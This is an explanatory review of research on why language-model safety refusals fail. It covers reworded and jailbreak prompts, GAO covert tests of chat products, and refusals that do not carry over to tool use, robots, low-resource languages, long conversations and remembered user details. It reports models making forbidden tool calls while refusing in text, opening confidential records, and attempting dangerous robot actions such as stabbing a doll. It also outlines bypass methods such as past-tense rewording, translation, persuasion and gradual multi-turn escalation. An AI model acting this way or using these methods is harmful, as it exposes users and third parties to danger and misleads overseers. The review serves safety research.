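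Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful prompts that earlier projects had reworded with slang, technical terms, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. The typical model refused 32% of them. Counting the other 68% as failures would overstate the failure rate, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for common phrases. When they audited 135 of the replies labelled as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that didn't use those phrases.

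If those 135 replies were typical, the failure rate would be about 7% (68% × 13/135), a tenth of the 68% suggested by the phrase search. It could be somewhat higher, since replies were limited to 256 tokens and some may have ended before the harmful part. This is still far below the rates in *Intent Laundering*, but the prompts and models differ too much to say why. The difference between 68% and 7% does show that refusal rates alone can greatly exaggerate how badly a model handles rewording.

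There is less recent evidence about closed models. The newest closed model in *Intent Laundering* is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. According to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University tested models from three leading companies, including GPT-5 mini, and concluded that people can get around protections with basic persuasion.

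### Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that on every platform the testers' prompts triggered safeguards, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. They then got round these safeguards with common techniques.

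All four platforms produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The information was not new, but assembling it without the platforms would have taken weeks or months.

This is strong evidence that safeguards on widely used products can fail against a determined person. It doesn't show how often they fail, because the testers could keep trying and GAO's summary gives no failure rates. The evidence also doesn't include a comparison between two versions of the same request, so it can't show which change made the difference.

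The tests also covered whole products, including their filters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between blocking by a filter on the request, refusal by the model, and blocking by a filter on the answer. On a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Claude Opus 5's provider blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. Someone who saw only the 23.6% total might credit the model's training with refusals that mostly came from a separate classifier.

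A product may also fail because a filter missed a reworded request. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models, OpenAI's input filters blocked an average of 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. More safety fine-tuning data for the model would not fix a filter. GAO's testers had accounts suspended and information removed, which suggests that they too had to get past safeguards beyond the model's own refusals.

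### Other explanations for wording failures

Even when a test isolates the model and confirms that the rewording preserved people's aims, a coverage gap is only one possible cause of a failed refusal. Another is the conflict between helpfulness and refusal that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. To test it, they kept harmful requests in plain words and added an instruction about how the answer should begin. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. The rate was 25% with instructions discouraging the usual language of refusal, and zero when they reversed those instructions.

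The harmful request was equally explicit in both versions in each comparison, so the model could recognise it as easily in one as in the other. The sample was small (22% is seven of 32 prompts). The safety data might also have lacked the added instructions, in which case the conflict would itself be a kind of coverage gap.

Refusal may also depend on the first words of an answer. Mishra and colleagues describe earlier research on "shallow" safety training, which mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that starts with an apology will usually continue to refuse, but one that starts helpfully may go on to comply, even if its training data contained many similar harmful requests. Rewording a request could then cause a failure just by making the usual apology less likely.

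A model might also recognise the harm in a reworded request and help anyway. Mishra and colleagues tested for this using the models' internal activations at the end of the user's message, a point where the activations mostly did not reflect whether the model would refuse. A simple classifier trained on these activations caught 31% of the reworded harmful prompts, about the same share as the models refused, when both had the same rate of false alarms. This gives little support to the idea that the models recognise much more harm than they act on, although a better classifier might find signs that this one missed.

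The explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Add refusals in the missing wording to one copy of the model, and the same number of ordinary refusals to another | Failures on held-out requests in that wording fall much further in the first copy |
| Conflict between aims | Keep the harmful request the same, and remove or reverse the competing instruction | Failures fall without any new training |
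| Dependence on the first words | Fix the opening words of the answer to explicit requests that the training data covered | The model helps with requests that it otherwise refuses |
| Harm recognised but ignored | Read the model's activations before it begins to answer | The activations reveal harm in requests that the model goes on to answer |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. For example, dependence on triggering cues could come from pretraining, or from a coverage gap if the safety data contains mostly explicit requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates the sensitivity they measured, but they suggest measuring it at several points during training. If the sensitivity is present before safety training begins, the safety data can't be its original source, though better data might still reduce it.

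## Testing whether refusals in chat carry over to tools and robots

A model that refuses in chat to explain how to alter a school's records may still alter them if it has a tool for editing the database. To test for this, researchers keep the harm the same and change the setting instead of the wording.

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues tested a browser agent built on GPT-4o. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the agent's prompts, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

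### Measuring what carries over

The researcher writes each harmful request in two versions. In the chat version, a student might ask how to change a grade without the teacher noticing, and the model can only reply. In the other version, the model has a tool for changing grades and the student asks it to make the change. A tool call is a short structured message that names the tool and its inputs, so a program can check it against fixed rules, such as requiring an approval number for a grade change.

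The simplest measure is the share of all harmful requests that lead to an unsafe call, but this mixes two problems, as these invented counts for 200 requests show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 150 | 50 |
| Unsafe call after a chat refusal | 45 | 15 |
| Answered in chat | 50 | 150 |
| Unsafe call after a chat answer | 30 | 90 |
| Unsafe calls as a share of all requests | 37.5% | 52.5% |
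| Unsafe calls as a share of requests refused in chat | **30%** | **30%** |

Model B makes more unsafe calls overall only because it refuses less often in chat. Its refusals carry over just as well as Model A's, so its developer should start by improving chat refusals. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls the measure in the last row "conditioned divergence".

The measure does not make models perfectly comparable. Model B may refuse only the most blatant requests, in which case its 30% is based on requests that are easier to recognize as harmful. Random variation can also inflate the figure. If 10% of the requests refused in chat would get an answer on a second try, tools might account for only about 20 of the 30 points. Sending each chat request twice would show how much the answers vary by chance.

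### How often refusals fail to carry over

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had three versions, one in chat, one with tools, and one with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. They used fixed rules for 20 forbidden actions to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. They tested five open models, each on 384 harmful requests in all three versions.

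| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, with added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over more than twice as often as Llama's. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped every model. Compared with a neutral system prompt, they cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

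The tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not, so the wording changed along with the setting. Command R's low figure also partly reflects how rarely it uses tools. It called one on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama, so a test without harmless requests would have made Command R look more careful than it is.

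A model can also do harm without calling a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small open models harmful requests with a web address and a tool to fetch the page. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the requests, the lowest rate of the seven, but it often gave harmful answers from memory, and 67% of all its responses were harmful.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models from early 2026, checking each run for both written refusals and forbidden tool calls. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refusal does not always contradict the call, because the model refused in its final message, after making the calls. It may have opened confidential records, seen what they contained and declined to pass them on. But someone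 who read only the refusal would not know that the model had opened the records.

Tools can weaken refusals even when they are not used to do harm. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that read images, with and without tools for tasks such as cropping a picture or extracting its text, and scored only the final written answer. With tools, the failure rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. The rise averaged 5.7 points, ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate rose from 33% to 48% when it used Google's own image tools. These are changes in the overall failure rate, so they are not comparable with conditioned divergence.

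### Which part of the agent's input weakens refusal

An agent's input usually includes a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and tool specifications. The specifications list each tool's name, purpose and inputs in a structured format meant for software.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, while adding parts of an agent setup in steps. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in plain chat and 96% when the system prompt described it as an agent. When it could also see the tools but was told to answer in prose, it refused 40%. When it was told to use the tools, it refused 10%.

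The other models followed the same pattern, with refusals falling by 16 to 67 points in total. Describing the model as an agent made little difference, but showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight. Some of this drop could come from a change in scoring at the same step. A model judged the answers given without tools, and a program checked the rest for tool calls.

#### Refusal directions

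Researchers can also look for the responsible part inside the model. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and for many harmless ones, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is the refusal direction. A new request's score measures how far its activations extend along that direction:

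score = activations · direction

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If harmful requests average (5, 6) and harmless ones average (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 7.8 along this direction, and the harmless average scores 2.8. A harmful request with activations (4, 5) in chat scores 6.4. If adding tools changes its activations to (3, 3), its score falls to 4.2, which is closer to the harmless average.

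The name comes from earlier experiments in which removing this direction suppressed refusals and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. The name fits some models better than others. When Gupta and colleagues removed the direction, chat refusals fell in three of their models but rose in Qwen and Gemma.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used refusal directions to compare the parts of an agent's input. They took 400 harmful requests and had a model rewrite each one as a similar harmless request. They calculated the refusal direction from some of these pairs in chat, kept it fixed, and scored the remaining pairs as they added each part of the input. The figures below give the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

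| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Specifications in the original format, but with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
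| Chat padded to the length of the full agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

Adding the specifications caused the largest fall in every model. Rewriting them as plain text reversed most of that fall, while replacing their content with nonsense words made little difference. Their format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do.

Pan and colleagues then subtracted the average shift that the format causes in Llama's activations, and refusals of harmful agent tasks rose from 5% to 47.5%. Doubling the strength of the subtraction made 77.5% of the outputs malformed, so this method works better as a test of the cause than as a safeguard.

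They also had four models judge each AgentHarm request before acting on it. When the specifications were in plain text for the judging step, the average refusal rate rose from 24% to 71%. With the original format it reached only 45%, which supports the idea that format matters. GPT-5.4 mini, however, refused more often with the original format (66%) than with plain text (57%).

#### Registering harm without refusing

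Rodríguez and colleagues stress that models retain information about harm when tools are present. In their eight models, a direction calculated from chat still separated harmful from harmless requests in that setting, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91. This is broadly consistent with the 0.74 to 0.82 that Pan and colleagues found. In both studies, tools generally weakened the separation but left it well above chance.

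Rodríguez and colleagues also compared refusals with and without tools for requests with the same harm score. The models were less likely to refuse with tools, and the difference was largest for requests with the lowest harm scores. A request made with tools therefore needs a higher harm score before the models refuse it.

A weaker signal along the refusal direction explains only part of this. In Gupta and colleagues' study, adding tools lowered the average score along this direction in four of the five models, and low scores predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring the scores to their chat levels prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. In the fifth, Gemma, it prevented 90%, almost entirely by stopping the model from calling any tool.

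### Robots

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot. One task was to stab a baby doll. The others sounded more ordinary and included putting a pressurised can on a burner and putting a lithium power bank in water.

| Setting | Share refused |
|---|---|
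| User asks for written instructions | 73% |
| Model has a robot and must write a plan | 84% |
| Model writes code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Model sees camera images and moves the simulated grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Model sees camera images and sets the simulated robot's joint angles | 19% |

Six of the models then controlled a real robot in 864 trials. They refused 18% of the trials in which they moved the grippers, close to the simulated rate. When three of the models controlled the joints, they refused 41%, somewhat more than the 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on the real robot.

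Some of these failures have little to do with refusal training. Two models described the doll as a bag, so they could not have recognised the harm. Others identified the objects but missed the danger. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed, yet tried to pour them together in 18 of 21 trials. In 174 runs where a model put the can on the burner, the model never mentioned pressure or fire.

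The object list tests whether poor vision explains the result. In the written plans, models with the list refused the burner, toaster and power bank tasks in 172 of 210 samples. When they had the same list but controlled the simulated grippers, they refused none of these tasks. Poor vision therefore can't explain the whole drop in refusals, but poor reasoning still could. Writing a plan may lead a model to think about consequences that it doesn't consider while choosing the next movement.

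GPT-5.6 Sol showed the clearest failure to carry refusals over. It refused every time it was asked for a written plan to stab the doll, but in simulation, with the same object list, it identified the doll as the target and attempted the stab every time. The doll task also produced the opposite pattern, as both Claude models gave written instructions for it every time, even though models refused it more often than any other task when they controlled the robot. Each task had only one wording, so the overall percentages could change considerably with different tasks.

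### Three possible causes

These comparisons don't show how training produced the difference, because the researchers tested finished models without access to their original training data. Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell which stage of training is responsible. Experiments that add training are more informative because the researchers know what they added.

#### The request loses prominence

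As an agent works, tool outputs accumulate between the user's request and the final answer, which may reduce the request's influence. If this were the main cause of failures, an agent's first tool call would be about as safe as its reply in chat, and failures would increase with each tool output.

Takehi and colleagues found some support for this. Among requests that the models refused without tools, failures were close to zero when the model made no tool call, and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more calls. This could also happen because a model that is going to refuse has no reason to use tools. They found better evidence by repeating the original request and image just before the final answer, which reduced the failure rate by 7.6% on average. This is not decisive either, because a reminder might also help in a long chat without tools.

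The tools' output seemed to have little effect on failures. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to a failure rate of 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for a real one.

Loss of prominence cannot explain failures that occur before any tool output exists. Rodríguez and colleagues found fewer refusals as soon as the tools were visible, and Nawal and colleagues measured the decision to make the first tool call. Length alone is also a poor explanation, since Pan and colleagues found that padding a chat to the length of an agent's input had little effect. Accumulating outputs are probably not the main cause of the failures, though they may make long tasks riskier.

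#### Safety data without tools

If a model has seen refusals only in chat, it may not have learned to refuse when tools are available. Anthropic said its harmlessness data for Claude 4 was nearly all chat without tools, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is correct, adding refusals with tools to the training data should reduce unsafe calls much more than adding the same number of chat refusals.

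Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, tested the first half of this prediction. They fine-tuned three open models on harmful agent tasks with refusals and on harmless tasks with completed work. Refusals on AgentHarm's harmful tasks rose sharply, and over-refusal rose too:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 80% | 0% → 3% |
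| Qwen-2.5-7B | 22% → 86% | 0% → 6% |
| Functionary-Small | 53% → 89% | 1% → 13% |

A comparison with chat refusals is missing. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers. None of these examples involved tools. The rate of harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and these models still called the tool for 95% to 99% of harmless requests. The other four models gave unclear results because they made fewer harmless calls or produced broken output. Each model had only one training run.

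Refusals learned from examples without tools can therefore carry over to tool calls, at least in some models. This suggests that a model need not see tools in its safety data before it can refuse to use them. Neither study compared the two kinds of data on the same model, so it is still unclear whether examples with tools work better. Nawal and colleagues suggest a closely related comparison for future work.

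#### Later training on agent tasks

Developers often train a model on agent tasks after teaching it to refuse. If this later training weakens refusals, the model should become less safe even when every agent task is harmless.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models refused fewer harmful tasks after being trained on harmless web and coding tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's success on ordinary web tasks rose from 2% to 22%, but it also completed 62% of harmful web tasks, up from 24%, and its refusals fell from 32% to 8%. In coding, refusals fell in all five models tested, although only from 40% to 37% in GPT-4o mini.

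A model can complete more harmful tasks without refusing fewer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B completed 57% of the harmful web tasks, up from 14%, even though its refusals rose from 3% to 13%. Much of the increase in completions must have come from the model getting better at web tasks in general. The three open models had also refused at most 32% of the harmful web tasks before this training, so the training could not have been the only cause of their low refusal rates.

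The training seems to reduce refusals partly by changing the first words of the answer. Before the training, all of Llama's refusals of web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was much more likely to open by starting the task. Making the trained model begin with "I can't" led it to refuse every harmful web task, but also cut its success on harmless ones from 22% to 10%.

Reinforcement learning can weaken safety in ways that ordinary refusal tests miss. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen and Llama models for answering harmless questions with a search tool. The trained models' ordinary refusal scores stayed within a point of the original models'. But when the researchers made the models search before they could refuse, the safety scores of their search queries were up to about 70% lower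 than the original models'. The researchers suggest that the reward favoured queries that closely repeat the question, which is useful for trivia but unsafe for a harmful request. Penalising queries whose activations resembled those of harmful searches restored the original level of safety, even though the training still used only harmless questions.

Missing safety data and later agent training may together weaken refusals when a model has tools. Harmless agent tasks add many examples of acting with tools, while chat-only safety data adds no examples of refusing to use them, so the model could learn the shortcut of complying whenever tools are present. Pan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the effect of the specification format.

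A developer could separate the two causes by testing, immediately before and after agent training, whether a model refuses harmful requests when it has tools. If unsafe tool calls were already common before that training, this would suggest that the safety data was the cause, provided the model could already use the tools well enough for the test to be fair.

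## Testing other languages, long conversations and remembered personal details

Besides tool use, safety data made of single English prompts leaves out other languages, conversations with many turns, and details that an assistant has saved about its user.

### Other languages

#### What the datasets contain

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* audits 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent languages with few, some and many resources. It assesses each language in a dataset separately, because a dataset listed as covering 14 languages may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them. This gave 25 subsets, with seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. The table shows the best data source the audit found for each of its six harm categories. "Native" means text that people originally wrote in that language.

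| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Translated and culturally adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, but only incitement | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Translated and culturally adapted | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

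Coverage for safety fine-tuning is worse than the table suggests, because nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili data is social media posts labelled for hate or misinformation. These can train a classifier, but they aren't requests to a model. The only native Hausa prompts in the audit are 14 from *LSR* (2026), a small test for West African languages, and no other native speaker reviewed them. The only native Swahili requests are a minority of the tasks in a test of agents. By comparison, one French dataset alone has about 900 native prompts.

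Most of the rest is translated. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes translation as still the main way of making such datasets. Translation quality can vary within a single project. One pipeline in the audit translated the same kinds of English material into Hausa and Swahili. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93 for translation quality. The Hausa ones scored 66, below the project's minimum of 70, but the developers released them anyway.

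The audit covers only public data, and one person assessed each subset. Companies may depend on translation too. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), developers of safety classifiers now report covering 17 or even 119 languages, using multilingual data that relies heavily on text machine-translated from English.

#### Failure rates by language

Researchers test a model's safety in another language by translating harmful requests, asking native speakers to check the meaning, and comparing the model's responses to each matched pair. They need a separate label for garbled or irrelevant answers, which would otherwise count as safe. *RedVox* (2026), a test of eight speech models, labels such answers "safe by accident". These answers made up 9.9% of the responses from GPT-realtime2, the safest model overall. Across all eight models, the failure rate was 5.1% in English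 and 10.0% in the other languages.

The safety gap between languages used to be much larger. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach raised GPT-4's failure rate on harmful requests from under 1% to 79% by translating them into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The average failure rate was 24.5% in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The gap was close to zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the older Llama-3.1-8B.

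*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores, both in English and across four languages (English and three others). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, so its average for the other three must be about 0.49.

Smaller models still have clear safety gaps between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to none of 75 English prompts, but to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. On the *LSR* prompts, models refused about 90% of the time in English and 40% in Hausa, but 14 prompts per language are too few for a precise estimate.

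Models sometimes fail safety tests more often in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 combinations of model and sampling settings on MultiJail. The failure rate was highest in English for 22 of them, including all 16 for Grok. Grok's failure rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding explains little of this difference, since only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed that it hadn't understood.

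In the main experiment of *ROK-FORTRESS*, translating requests into Korean lowered the average harm score of 14 models by about 10 points. Korean answers were about half as long, which may have left less room for harmful detail. However, the pattern was the same when answers were simply labelled harmful or not. Moving the requests to a Korean setting lowered the score by another 4.5 points.

A translated test can miss what local users ask. *IndicSafe* (2026) instead gave ten models culturally grounded prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and 18.7% of the responses were unsafe. Such prompts are more realistic but harder to pair with an English version.

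#### Missing safety data or weak ability

A model may answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it never learned to refuse in Yoruba, or because it barely understands the language. Testing it on harmless Yoruba requests can help distinguish these causes. If the model answers those well and also gives useful answers to harmful requests, poor understanding of Yoruba is an unlikely explanation. If its answers to both are muddled, more refusal examples may not help much.

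*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Yoruba and Khmer. In the low-resource group, they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests. The 56% of harmful requests they didn't refuse in that group were not necessarily all safety failures, since some of the answers may have been useless.

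Aziz and colleagues also calculated a harm direction from the models' activations in the high-resource languages, much as other researchers did to study tools. This direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, with scores mostly above 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing, so the models usually detected the harm. But harmful requests had lower values along the direction than they did in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

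*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is less hopeful. It concludes from correlational evidence that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to what models learn about harm in English. The two results may be partly compatible, because Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, and in two of their three models removing the pooled direction suppressed refusals more than removing the English one. Neither result shows that missing safety data caused the failures, since a shortage of pretraining text could also weaken the signal.

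Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate several influences on whether an answer is safe:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = a × [(model's safety + its adjustment for the language) − (prompt's difficulty + language's difficulty + remaining gap)]

The remaining gap is the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Suppose *a* is 1, the model's safety is 3 and the prompt's difficulty is 1. In English the other terms are zero, so x = 2 and the chance of a safe answer is 88%. If the language adds 0.2 and the remaining gap is 1, x falls to 0.8 and the chance to 69%. Most of that drop is specific to the prompt, so it wouldn't show up in an average for the language.

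Translation quality, the most obvious alternative explanation, accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the remaining gap. It mattered more in extreme cases, such as a prompt in which a translator had turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts they checked, so researchers should check translations even in an established test set.

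### Long conversations

Most of the main public safety datasets contain only single messages. The language audit found only one multi-turn safety dataset for Hausa and Swahili within its scope, and it was synthetic and machine-translated. The audit suggests that this shortage may help explain why models resist single translated requests but still fail in long conversations.

#### Measurements over many turns

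*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 in English and four African languages. With single harmful requests, only DeepSeek's failure rate exceeded 10% in any language. With scripted conversations in English, failure rates ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini.

They then had people continue the conversations with three of the models, adapting to each reply for up to ten messages. These are the average failure rates:

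| Language | Fixed script | Person adapting to replies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Swahili | 62% | 63% |
| isiZulu | 49% | 62% |
| isiXhosa | 46% | 58% |

The English figures count against the audit's explanation. English has by far the most safety data, yet its failure rate was the highest with fixed scripts and nearly the highest with people. A shortage of data in African languages can't explain English's high failure rate, but a shortage of multi-turn data in every language could.

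Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages, partly because native speakers did better than machine-translated scripts. But failures also rose by 15 points when people replaced the scripts in English, which needed no translation, so people may have succeeded mainly because they could respond to what the model said. The results from the fixed scripts support the conclusion better, because isiZulu and isiXhosa had both the worst translations and more irrelevant answers.

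The comparison between single requests and conversations is also hard to interpret. The 47 single prompts and 55 conversations came from different datasets, and the second dataset included only conversations that had already succeeded against a model. A long conversation, like repeated rewording, gives the user more chances to get a harmful answer, so failures could rise even if the model's safeguards never weakened.

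A fairer test would make the same harmful request alone, after a harmless conversation, and after an equally long conversation that gradually leads up to it. If failures rise after the harmless conversation, length is part of the problem. If they rise only after the gradual one, the model is probably failing to connect the messages or treating the earlier ones as justification. Tests of agents should also include tool outputs, which lengthen the conversation without any new message from the user.

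In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. This is strong evidence that the problem occurred in a real product, but the statement doesn't include failure rates by conversation length or indicate whether the training data lacked long conversations.

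#### Harmful aims and growing distress

A person planning to hurt someone may reveal the aim over several ordinary-looking questions. The model should then refuse the dangerous part, even if it would have answered the same question asked alone. If a user instead becomes more hopeless over an evening, the model should withhold information about methods of self-harm, but a bare refusal could leave the person without support.

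Some risky conversations contain no request that the model should refuse. OpenAI describes a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and says they can drive around the clock. It wants the model to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. Counting refusals would not distinguish a good answer from a bad one here, so researchers need to define the right response at each stage of the conversation, ideally with clinicians.

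According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that later changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate could be small or very large. A 50% improvement could mean a rise in safe responses from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

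### Remembered personal details

Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. The papers on the main public safety datasets don't describe any examples that include such saved facts. Training on these datasets would therefore include few cases where a harmful request appears alongside true, harmless details about the person making it.

Guo and colleagues tested models on 750 harmful requests, with and without memories from the chat histories of ten fictional users. They tried five memory systems, each retrieving three memories per request. The instructions were the same with and without memories, so the memories were the main difference. An automatic judge scored the answers, and its scores matched people's on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

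| Model | Failure rate without memories | With memories, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Failures rose in every combination, even though the memories contained no attack. A harmless history makes a harmful request look justified, an effect Guo and colleagues call intent legitimation. In their example, a model that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires.

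The best rival explanation, that any extra text distracts the model, does not fully account for the results. More memories did cause more failures. With one memory system, GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 26.4% with one memory to 31.9% with ten. But the subject of the memories also mattered. Adding conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, raised failures mainly for harmful requests on a related subject, while failures for other requests stayed level or fell. A control with the same number of irrelevant memories would test the distraction explanation more directly.

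The researchers also had a model write 1,986 harmful requests to suit each user's life. Without memories, Qwen3-235B failed on 11.4% of these, about the same as on the original requests. With memories from one system, it failed on 29.3%. The failure rate was 40.8% for a user who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally, and 15.9% for one whose chats were mostly about daily routines.

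Some of the increase may not be harmful. One request in the set asks for the best way to get someone fired, and a good answer could change if the model knows that this person has been harassing the user. The histories were also partly synthetic, each harmful request was a single message, and none of the assistants had other tools. The results show that memories can weaken refusals, but the effect may be considerably larger or smaller in real products.

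Guo and colleagues tried adding a reminder not to let personal details justify unsafe requests. With one memory system, GPT-4o mini's failure rate fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the 23.1% it had without any memories. The reminder must have done more than cancel the effect of the memories, probably because it also included instructions to refuse several broad kinds of request.

Remembered information can also make a model safer. OpenAI now keeps short, temporary notes about serious warning signs from earlier conversations. It reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but it again doesn't give the starting rates. A test of memory should therefore include histories that make a request more worrying as well as ones that make it look innocent.

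### Choosing what to test first

A developer can start by counting how many harmful requests arrive in each context. A small pilot with matched pairs then shows roughly how much each context raises the failure rate. These figures are invented:

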